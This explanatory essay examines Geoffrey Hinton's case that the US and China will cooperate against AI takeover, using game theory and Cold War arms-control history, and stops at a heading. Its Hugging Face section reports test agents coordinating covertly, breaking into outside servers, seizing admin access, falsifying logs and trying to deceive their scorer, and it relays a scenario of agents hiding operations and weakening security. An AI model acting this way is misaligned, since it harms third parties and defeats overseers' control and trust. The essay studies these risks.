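# Geoffrey Hinton's case for United States–China cooperation against AI takeover

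## Hinton, AI takeover and the rivalry between the United States and China

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, argues that rival governments, especially those of the United States and China, will cooperate to stop artificial intelligence from seizing control because none of them wants to lose power to it. He compares this to the Cold War, when enemies worked together to avoid a nuclear war. He made this argument to an audience in Shanghai in July 2025.

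People listen to Hinton's warnings partly because the technology is built on his own work. He did much of his research on neural networks at the University of Toronto. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of those connections, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* recounts that one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, became a leading scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hinton joined Google in 2013. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

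When people asked Geoffrey Hinton why he worked on AI, he used to quote J. Robert Oppenheimer on the pull of a "technically sweet" problem. He no longer does, according to Alpañés (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. In 2023 he resigned as a vice president at Google, partly to warn about the dangers of AI. He told Margaret Hoover in November 2026, on the American television programme *Firing Line*, that he also left because he was old and wanted to watch more Netflix. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) published a translation of that interview as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), or "China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does".

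Hinton fears an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes and people cannot reverse it. Official texts more often use the term "loss of control", which means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. The two overlap, but a system that nobody can stop might still control very little. Hinton worries mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

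### From goals to control

Hinton's argument begins with agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent has to break a large task into smaller aims, or subgoals, and some subgoals help with almost any task. One is staying in operation, because an agent cannot finish its work if someone switches it off. Another is gaining control over computers, money and people's decisions. An agent can adopt these subgoals without a programmer writing them in. Hinton says that an AI will "want" to survive, but his argument assumes only that it will act in ways that keep it running. The argument does not depend on his view that AI systems may have subjective experience.

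Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people asked for less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in. More intelligence seems to help here, but a system can understand what people meant without giving it much weight, and Hinton says that today's systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they are given. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview with the *Atlantic* in which he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". On this account, an AI could take over without malice, and the takeover would not necessarily end in extinction.

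Hinton argued on *Firing Line* that a superintelligence would give the person holding its off switch excellent reasons not to press it. AI systems are already about as good as people at persuasion, he said, and a superintelligence would be far better. He has held this view for years, and Hogg (2023) reported much the same prediction in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*. This is a good objection to relying on one person who talks to the system. It has less force against an automatic cut-off or a switch held by people who never see what the system writes, though a capable enough system might get around those by hacking.

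Hinton also argues that smarter things tend to be in charge of dumber things, as he told Ian Bremmer in an interview for GZERO Media (2025). According to Fortune (2025), the only exception he can cite is a baby controlling its mother. This is the weakest part of the case. Plenty of clever people take orders from less clever employers, generals and ministers. Hinton can fairly reply that the gaps between people are tiny compared with the one he has in mind. But his examples are animals, which evolved a drive to survive and to get their way. An AI has a similar drive only if the argument about subgoals is right, so the pattern adds little independent support.

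Hinton does not expect people to stay in charge of systems much smarter than themselves, so he wants developers to build systems that care about people as a mother cares about her baby. This is a version of alignment, the field's term for making an AI system's aims match what its makers or humanity want. Alignment is hard because engineers do not write a neural network's knowledge into it. Hinton explained to Hoover that they write the program that determines how the network learns from data, and then have only a partial idea of what it learned. In his view, present methods produce systems that are very smart and fixated on reward, and very little research goes into making them care about people.

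### How likely, and how soon

Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI will kill off humanity within the next few decades. He also believes people will not keep control of superintelligence, which implies that extinction is less likely than some loss of power, perhaps to systems that treat people well.

The number is a guess. The podcast notes for *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* describe it as Hinton's way of admitting that he has no more idea than anyone else. His public statements are also not fully consistent. In October 2026 the headline of Alpañés's article quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". A month later, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he said there was a "significant chance" of extinction. These statements contradict each other if treated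 as measurements, and are better read as warnings that the risk is too large to ignore.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has attacked the estimate as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific. Hinton said that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a modest probability can justify a lot of caution, but it doesn't answer Huang's complaint, because it gives no evidence that the probability is 10%. It also leaves out what people would lose by staying off the bus, and Hinton himself expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine.

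He dealt less well with an argument from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who agrees that AI poses urgent risks but thinks that talk of extinction is overhyped and distracts policymakers. When Hoover put this to him, Hinton contrasted experts who had left AI companies to speak out with people who own those companies and want no regulation. That contrast may help in deciding whom to trust about the industry, but it doesn't answer Li's point about the size of the risk and the best use of attention.

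Hinton used to think that superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but his timeline has shortened. On *Firing Line*, as 观察者网 translated it, he said that insiders at the big technology companies now fear it could arrive within the next few years, and that they do not know how to control it. He pointed out that AI now writes almost all the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and speeds up its research. In September he had told reporters at the US Capitol that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. The insiders are anonymous and their fears are reported second-hand, but the speed-up Hinton describes gives some reason to take them seriously. The timeline matters a great deal to his argument about governments because agreements between rival states usually take years.

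### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hinton can now point to a real event in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. In the *Guardian* interview that Constantin reported, Hinton said that people used to dismiss the idea of rogue agents communicating with each other, and that it had now come true.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. About 1,200 agents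 used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information on how the automatic scorer worked, rather than the answers. Within hours the agents had a trick that produced the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they tried to deceive it. There was no such check, and the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)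 puts it. In the process they gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and later to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hinton's retellings go a little beyond the record. On *Firing Line* he said that the agents had in effect tampered with the program that decides their reward. They did try, but it gained them nothing. He told the *Atlantic* that they conspired to deceive human researchers. The agents did work on falsifying the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs the investigators examined contained small falsifications, but the target was the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated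 to deceive humans".

The incident is good evidence for the first step of the takeover argument. The agents acquired passwords, servers and allies without being told to, because these helped with a narrow task. Some went on to gather access for the group after that access had stopped helping with their own task. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and concluded that the goal took priority.

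The evidence for a drive to survive is much weaker. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer behaved, which is nearly the opposite of self-preservation. The incident did not test Hinton's claim about the off switch. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. By the definition above, this was not a lasting loss of control, although for days no one at the company understood what the agents were doing.

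Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compared the attack with the cheating by AI systems known six months earlier and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, agents hide a lasting operation on the AI company's computers, draw in newer and more capable models, and weaken the security meant to find them. The company hands over more of its work to these systems, and governments and armies come to depend on them. Each stage is plausible, but the percentage is her judgement rather than a measurement. Cotra also grants that the July agents were not trying hard to be sneaky, though she thinks they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

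The investigation was limited mainly to July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could redact the report. The investigators had so many logs to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In its account, OpenAI agrees with the investigators on the main points and calls the incident a "warning shot".

### The American lead and the chip controls

At the end of 2026, the most capable models open to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. The gap is hard to state more exactly because it depends on which tests one trusts and because the leading companies keep stronger models in-house. A lead of months seems worth defending, but it could be lost. Technology executives met President Trump in September 2026, amid growing concern about AI models slipping out of control,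 and Trump said that the United States must not lose its lead over China, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Anthropic similarly says that it builds systems it considers dangerous because China might get there first if the company held back. Hinton told Kennedy that he was glad of the company's warnings but not convinced by that reason, and he would rather slow everything down.

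The United States protects its lead mainly through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Training and running the largest models takes huge numbers of these chips, and most of the best designs are American. The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip that the rules had kept out of China, to approved customers there. Export controls can slow a competitor, but they offer much less protection against a takeover, which could start with an American system as easily as with a Chinese one. The July agents were American, and OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

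## Why rival governments might share an interest in preventing takeover

Hinton's reason for expecting cooperation has changed little since the interviews he gave in early May 2023, after leaving Google. He told a technology conference on May 3 that "we're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In a CNN interview broadcast the same day, he compared takeover to a nuclear war, which everyone would lose, and said China and the United States should therefore be able to reach an agreement on it.

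The CNN interview also contains the main difficulty with the argument. Hinton explained that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems because "if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't," and it would be very hard to verify what anyone was doing, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023). He believed that both countries want to avoid a takeover, but that neither could count on the other to hold back. These beliefs are compatible, but the shared interest does not by itself remove the distrust.

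Hinton gave the fullest early version of this argument on May 9. In the transcript of PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he predicted that all the companies and countries would collaborate against takeover because none of them wants it, and he already drew the parallel with the Cold War. He said it was harder to see how collaboration would come about on all the other threats from AI. A few days earlier, he had told Geoff Bennett in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023) that this was one reason he wanted to talk about takeover.

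That month, Hinton also suggested that an agreement like the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good first step towards rules against weaponised AI, according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. He was worried that Vladimir Putin would build robots to kill Ukrainians. That danger comes from how governments use AI, whereas in a takeover they would lose control of it. The article notes that the convention did not prevent what investigators found were likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria.

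At a seminar of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in December 2024, Hinton said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose power to AI. In *Geoffrey Hinton: AI Could Unite Nations Against Common Existential Threat*, Shapiro (2024) quotes him as saying that countries would collaborate on preventing takeover because none of them wants it to happen. This version of the argument does not require rulers to care about humanity, only about staying in power.

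In 2025 Hinton stated the idea as a general rule, telling Jin and Qian (2025) in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that "people cooperate when interests are aligned." In December he added, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), that people compete when their interests are "anti-aligned". But he also told Zhao that he did not expect American cooperation while Donald Trump is in power. He hoped that some European countries, and maybe Singapore and South Korea, could start working together, with China as an important partner, and that the United States might join later. This is a large exception to his rule, since a shared interest is not enough to produce cooperation if one of the two leading countries stays out because of who governs it.

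By the autumn of 2026 Hinton was asking for more than he had in 2023. He joined calls to slow AI down (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*), and in October he and 400 scientists called for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin.

### The argument step by step

Hinton has never set the argument out formally, but his interviews contain all of these steps:

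1. An AI takeover would take power away from every government.
2. Governments know this, or will come to know it in time.
3. On this matter, one side's gain is not the other side's loss.
4. Rival governments will therefore cooperate to prevent a takeover.

The claim that every government would lose power is almost true by definition, since if people cannot control an AI, no government can either. A takeover might leave presidents and ministers in office with no decisions to make, but they would still have lost the power that Hinton thinks they want to keep.

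This claim is in some tension with Hinton's own remedy, a superintelligence with a mother's care for people. He told Zhao that in this picture "we're the babies", and he expects the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea because they want to be the boss. A ruling party determined to hold on to power would dislike it for the same reason. A caring AI that people had chosen to live under would not count as a takeover, but the party would no longer be in charge. So a government's wish to keep power gives it good reason to oppose a hostile AI, but little reason to help build the kind Hinton recommends.

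Hinton doesn't think governments in general understand the threat yet. According to 观察者网, he said on *Firing Line* in November 2026 that politicians had not really grasped it and were busy with other problems, such as discrimination, lost jobs and the effect on taxes. He thinks better of China's leaders, many of whom trained as engineers. *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* reports that he told the *Financial Times* that many Chinese officials have a deeper understanding of the danger. The argument therefore depends on governments coming to understand the threat soon, since Hinton's timeline is short.

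An AI takeover would almost certainly be a loss for both governments, but that doesn't mean they share an interest in the measures needed to prevent it. Every fishing country wants fish to be left for next year, yet fleets still overfish because each boat keeps its own catch and shares the damage with everyone else. Similarly, a country that slows its AI research bears the delay alone, while the added safety also benefits its rival.

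### Where Hinton expects no cooperation

Hinton told Zhao that there is "no way" countries will cooperate on cyberattacks, fake videos or lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. In these areas, an advantage for one country is a disadvantage for another. He also does not expect the two countries to help each other make AI smarter, because each wants to have the smartest. Besides AI takeover, he thinks their interests match only on preventing the use of AI to create new viruses, presumably because an epidemic would not stop at a border.

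Hinton seems to have become more pessimistic about weapons. In 2023 he suggested a treaty modelled on the chemical weapons ban. At the Swedish seminar in December 2024 he said that all the major arms suppliers were making autonomous weapons and would not slow down or regulate themselves. According to Shapiro, Hinton meant the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel.

Part of the problem with fake videos lies inside each country. Hinton said in the PBS interview of May 9 that governments ought to make people label such videos, just as they punish people for passing counterfeit money, but that "some politicians would like to lose democracy". Takeover could raise the same problem, since a country may benefit from caution while the officials, generals or company heads who decide gain from speed.

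Some of the AI abilities that the two governments want to use against each other are also ones an AI would need to take over. An AI that can break into foreign computers is a weapon, but it could also escape from its makers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at the time. If the two governments tried to limit such abilities to prevent takeover, each would be giving up something it wants to use against the other. Hinton's answer is to separate what an AI wants from how smart it is, and to seek cooperation only on what it wants.

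### A worked game

A simple game can test whether a shared fear of takeover is enough to stop a race. Hinton does not use this game, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Two governments each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without being sure what the other will do.

Without the risk of takeover, an AI race between two governments can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, they spend a great deal and neither gets ahead, so each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. A government scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

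Now suppose that if one or both sides race, there is a probability q of an AI takeover, in which both would lose 10 points no matter who built the AI. A lone racer then expects 5 − 10q points and its rival expects −10q. If both race, each expects 1 − 10q.

| | No risk of takeover | 10% risk if anyone races | 30% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
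| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, −1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −3 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 0 each | −2 each |

If its rival holds back, a government does better by also holding back only when 3 is greater than 5 − 10q, which means the takeover risk q must be above 0.2. At a 10% risk, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments dread a takeover, but a 10% chance of losing 10 points lowers the payoff for racing alone only from 5 to 4, which is still more than the 3 points for holding back.

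At a 30% risk, there are two stable results. If each government expects the other to hold back, both do, and neither is tempted to cheat. If each expects the other to race, both race. A government that stopped alone would go from −2 to −3, because it would lose the race and still be exposed to the danger from its rival's AI. Hinton described this problem on CNN when he said that people in China would not stop if people in America did. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also warn that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff".

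The extra danger from a second racer could remove the bad result, but raising q does not, because a high q endangers a government equally whether it races or watches its rival race. Racing gains a government 1 point when its rival is also racing, so stopping while the rival continues is worthwhile only if a second racer raises the probability of takeover by more than 0.1.

How much risk a second racer adds depends partly on the technology. If each country's project carried an independent 30% risk, the chance that at least one of them led to a takeover would be 51%. The second project would add 21 percentage points, and a government would do better to stop even if its rival carried on. If the projects use similar methods and would fail for similar reasons, the second adds much less. It also adds little if the leader is bound to reach superintelligence first. But a close competitor may push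 the leader to hurry, making the leader's AI more dangerous.

A government also has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. With a 30% risk of takeover, and no extra danger from a second racer, holding back is the better bet only if the government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to about 67% if the risk is 25%, and falls to 25% if the risk is 50%. Governments that are more afraid of takeover therefore need less trust in each other to hold back.

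The loss of 10 points is arbitrary, and Hinton's supporters could fairly call it too small. If a takeover cost 100 points, a risk of just over 2% would be enough to deter a lone racer, and stopping alone would be worthwhile if a second racer added just over one percentage point of risk. Someone who expects a takeover to end in extinction will think even 100 is too low. This is a good reply if leaders weigh a small chance of losing everything that heavily, but politicians worried about an election or a rival often do not.

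### Why beliefs about the risk matter

Each government acts on its own estimate of q, which nobody can measure. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% would fall at or below the threshold in the game, but only because of the payoffs invented for it, and his estimate is not specific to the risk from a race. According to Fortune, he thinks nearly every expert would agree only that the chance of a takeover is between 1% and 99%. Two well-informed governments could honestly disagree within a range that wide.

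Suppose that one government puts the risk at 30% and the other at 5%. The less worried government expects 4.5 points from racing alone, which is more than the 3 it expects if neither races, and it also does better to race if its rival does. The more worried government can predict this, so it races too, because it expects −2 if it races and −3 if it doesn't. Avoiding a race therefore requires both governments to understand the danger, and each to know that the other does.

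Research that persuaded both governments the risk of AI takeover was high could do more to encourage cooperation than an appeal to their common humanity. But research could also persuade them that the risk was low. If that conclusion were correct, racing would be less of a problem, but if it were wrong, the governments would not act on the interest they still shared in preventing takeover.

The game tests Hinton's prediction too harshly in one respect. A government in the game has to give something up to hold back, but Hinton does not claim that either country will stop trying to build the smartest AI. In the PBS interview of May 9, 2023, he called the proposed pause "completely unrealistic". He asked instead for about half the money in AI to go into dealing with its dangers and keeping it under control, up from a share he put at about 1%. Joint work on a method for keeping AI from wanting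 control might require little sacrifice from a country and help it a lot, in which case its government would not be tempted to refuse.

Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) similarly write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about. The shared-interest argument is fairly convincing as a case for talks and some joint research, but much less convincing as a reason to expect the countries to slow down together, which Hinton now also wants.

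### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models the same problem in more detail. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

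Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

These teams all want to avoid a disaster, so they share the kind of interest that Hinton describes. They still take fewer precautions than they could, because a team that reduces its precautions slightly is slightly more likely to win, though it also accepts some extra danger. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is 1 or more.

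With µ at 1 and the highest enmity, this formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. So in this model the risk depends heavily on how much rivals dislike the thought of each other winning, even though they all dislike disaster equally.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42%. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead divided by its enmity, up to full safety, so it takes few precautions when it is only just ahead. This is worrying because American and Chinese developers follow each other's models closely. But the two governments should not necessarily hide everything,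 because secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

Like the simpler game, the model suggests that rivals who all fear the same disaster may still race towards it. It is more hopeful in one way, because it treats enmity as something people can change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They add that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium. In their model, though, a common fear is not enough to produce this cooperation, so people have to arrange it.

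The exact percentages mean little for the real race, partly because nobody knows how to measure µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. The teams in the model also choose only once and all have the same enmity, whereas governments can watch each other over years and change course, which gives them chances to build trust.

### Trusting one's own AI and fearing the rival's

A government might fear AI takeover in general and still believe that its own AI will stay obedient. Suppose that each side in the game puts the risk at 5% for its own project and 30% for its rival's. Each then expects 4.5 points from racing alone, so the danger no longer deters it. If the rival is already racing, each government believes that joining in adds only a little risk, so it still expects to do better by racing. Both governments could sincerely promise to prevent a takeover, each thinking mainly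 of the other's AI, and keep racing.

Hinton has described this kind of confidence among the leaders of technology companies. He told Zhao that they picture AI as a very intelligent executive assistant that does the work while they get the credit, like the captain in *Star Trek* who says "make it so". He calls this hopeless once the assistant is much smarter than the boss. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for his view, since OpenAI failed to keep its agents within the limits it had set. But a government could conclude that OpenAI was careless and that its own engineers would do better. The shared-interest argument works only if Hinton is right about obedience and rival governments believe that he is.

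A government may also fear its rival's victory as much as it fears a takeover. In the game, a government that holds back while its rival wins would then score −10 instead of 0. At a 30% risk of takeover, it would have to be about 89% sure that its rival would also hold back before holding back became the better choice, up from 50%. If the rival is racing, stopping alone would never be the better choice, however much danger a second racer added. *Racing to the Precipice* mentions an even worse case, in which teams hate each other so much that they prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leaves it out of the model.

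There is a good reason to rate an AI takeover as worse than defeat by another country, because people can recover from defeat, even if it takes generations, but a takeover is by definition irreversible. The motive Hinton gave in December 2024 weakens this argument. If the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about holding on to power, it may not matter much to the party whether it loses that power to an AI or to an American government that controls one. An American lead would not necessarily bring the party down, so the party would fear it as much as an AI takeover only if it expected Washington to use superintelligence to dominate China. Hinton himself told Zhao that Trump is determined to be completely dominant at AI, and a Chinese leader who agrees has a reason to keep racing.

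## The comparison with nuclear cooperation in the Cold War

Hinton's precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other almost everywhere but still cooperated to avoid a war that neither could have survived. Chinese and Western scientists also cited the Cold War in a joint statement in Beijing in 2024.

Reports differ on which cooperation Hinton has in mind. Some say he was referring to avoiding nuclear war. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late* says he spoke in Shanghai in 2025 about Soviet-American work on nuclear non-proliferation. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* says he cited arms control agreements.

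The comparison with nuclear cooperation fits Hinton's argument best when it refers to avoiding war, where neither side uses its weapons. It could also refer to arms control, where each side limits the weapons it has, or to non-proliferation, where countries with nuclear weapons keep them from everyone else. Applied to AI, non-proliferation would have the United States and China keep dangerous systems from everyone else, which might be useful but would do little to stop a takeover by an American or Chinese system.

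Russia Matters also reports that Hinton thought nobody could govern AI responsibly while the United States and China competed bitterly. His own precedent counts against that view, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached their nuclear agreements while competing bitterly.

### What the United States and the Soviet Union did

Scientists from the two sides were talking before their governments agreed on much. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the nuclear danger together, and the first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences were unofficial, so participants could try out ideas without committing their governments. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, and they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to know how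 much the governments would have done without them.

The governments moved faster after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

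Underground tests were harder to police because seismometers could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientists' calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty and continued to conduct them.

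The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for promising to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the treaty as a model for AI because it combines a commitment with independent checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency tracks nuclear material through declared facilities, inspects sites, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. But it mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons, so it is a poor model for checking the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

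In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own arsenals. One agreement restricted missile defences, and another, a five-year agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side counted the other's launchers with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. But the freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries kept fitting several to a single missile.

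Most of this cooperation came after both sides had large arsenals. At the time of the missile crisis, the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union more than 3,000. An American plan to put atomic energy under international control had failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. This history supports Hinton's claim that enemies can cooperate against a shared danger. It gives less reason to expect them to give up much or to act quickly, which matters because Hinton's timeline is short.

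Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a threat of that size can bring rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same. The Hugging Face attack has not had that effect so far. Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that many people now compare the AI race to the crisis, but that no grand truce on AI was in prospect when Xi Jinping visited the United States that September.

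It is also unclear how much cooperation helped prevent nuclear war. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the Cold War system of nuclear control remarkably successful, partly because no direct wars broke out between nuclear powers. This is slightly overstated, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999. The system also included NATO, early-warning networks and the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons, which worked by deterring adversaries rather than cooperating with them.

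Luck also played a part. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines the Cuban missile crisis and two scares in 1983, one of them a false alarm. In each case, someone's judgment proved better than the military doctrine of the time.

### How AI takeover differs from nuclear war

By 1962, two nuclear weapons had destroyed cities and governments had filmed hundreds of tests. Leaders argued about strategy, but they did not have to persuade each other of what the weapons could do. By contrast, an AI takeover has never happened, and experts disagree about whether one ever will.

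The source of the danger is different too. Each superpower feared an attack ordered by the other, and could deter it by threatening to strike back. That threat would not deter an AI that seizes power from the government that built it. The nearest equivalent is a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They would have to know how close a rival was to succeeding, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit.

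This difference helps Hinton's case in one respect. A country that gave up its missiles unilaterally would have been at its enemy's mercy, but a government that keeps its own AI under control benefits even if its rival does nothing.

A 1985 conversation between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev may be a better precedent than any of the treaties. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, recount that Reagan asked Gorbachev, on a walk in Geneva, whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded the Earth, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. As in Hinton's argument, the enemy would be neither government. Unlike the aliens, however, AI is built by people who can gain money or military advantage from it.

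Goldstein and Salib also point out that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals, whereas a country that holds back on AI gives up new medicines and economic growth. They conclude that AI disarmament is "a nonstarter". This is a strong objection to using the arms treaties as a model for a general halt. It has less force against a limit on the few most dangerous systems, which would leave most of the benefits in place.

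Daley adds that some arms control depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to accept limits or even to let a rival see how far ahead it was. The failure in 1946 lends this some support, because the Soviet Union did not want to freeze an American monopoly and the United States did not want to give it up first.

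The number of countries involved is less of a problem for the comparison. The two superpowers owned nearly all the warheads, so they could settle much between themselves even though France and China refused to sign the test ban. The United States and China are in a similar position in AI. But agreements would have to cover far more than the famous companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power.

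AI changes much faster than missiles did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Diplomats could spend two years negotiating a limit on systems that no longer matter by the time they agree.

Private companies also own most of the leading AI systems, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR is American and had Anthropic's consent. Chinese inspectors would find it much harder to get such access, and Chinese companies would be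 no more willing to admit American inspectors.

The remaining difference is that governments can count each other's nuclear weapons but not AI as a whole, although they can count chips. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, since AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories and talent (NIPP, 2026).

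### The Soviet biological weapons programme

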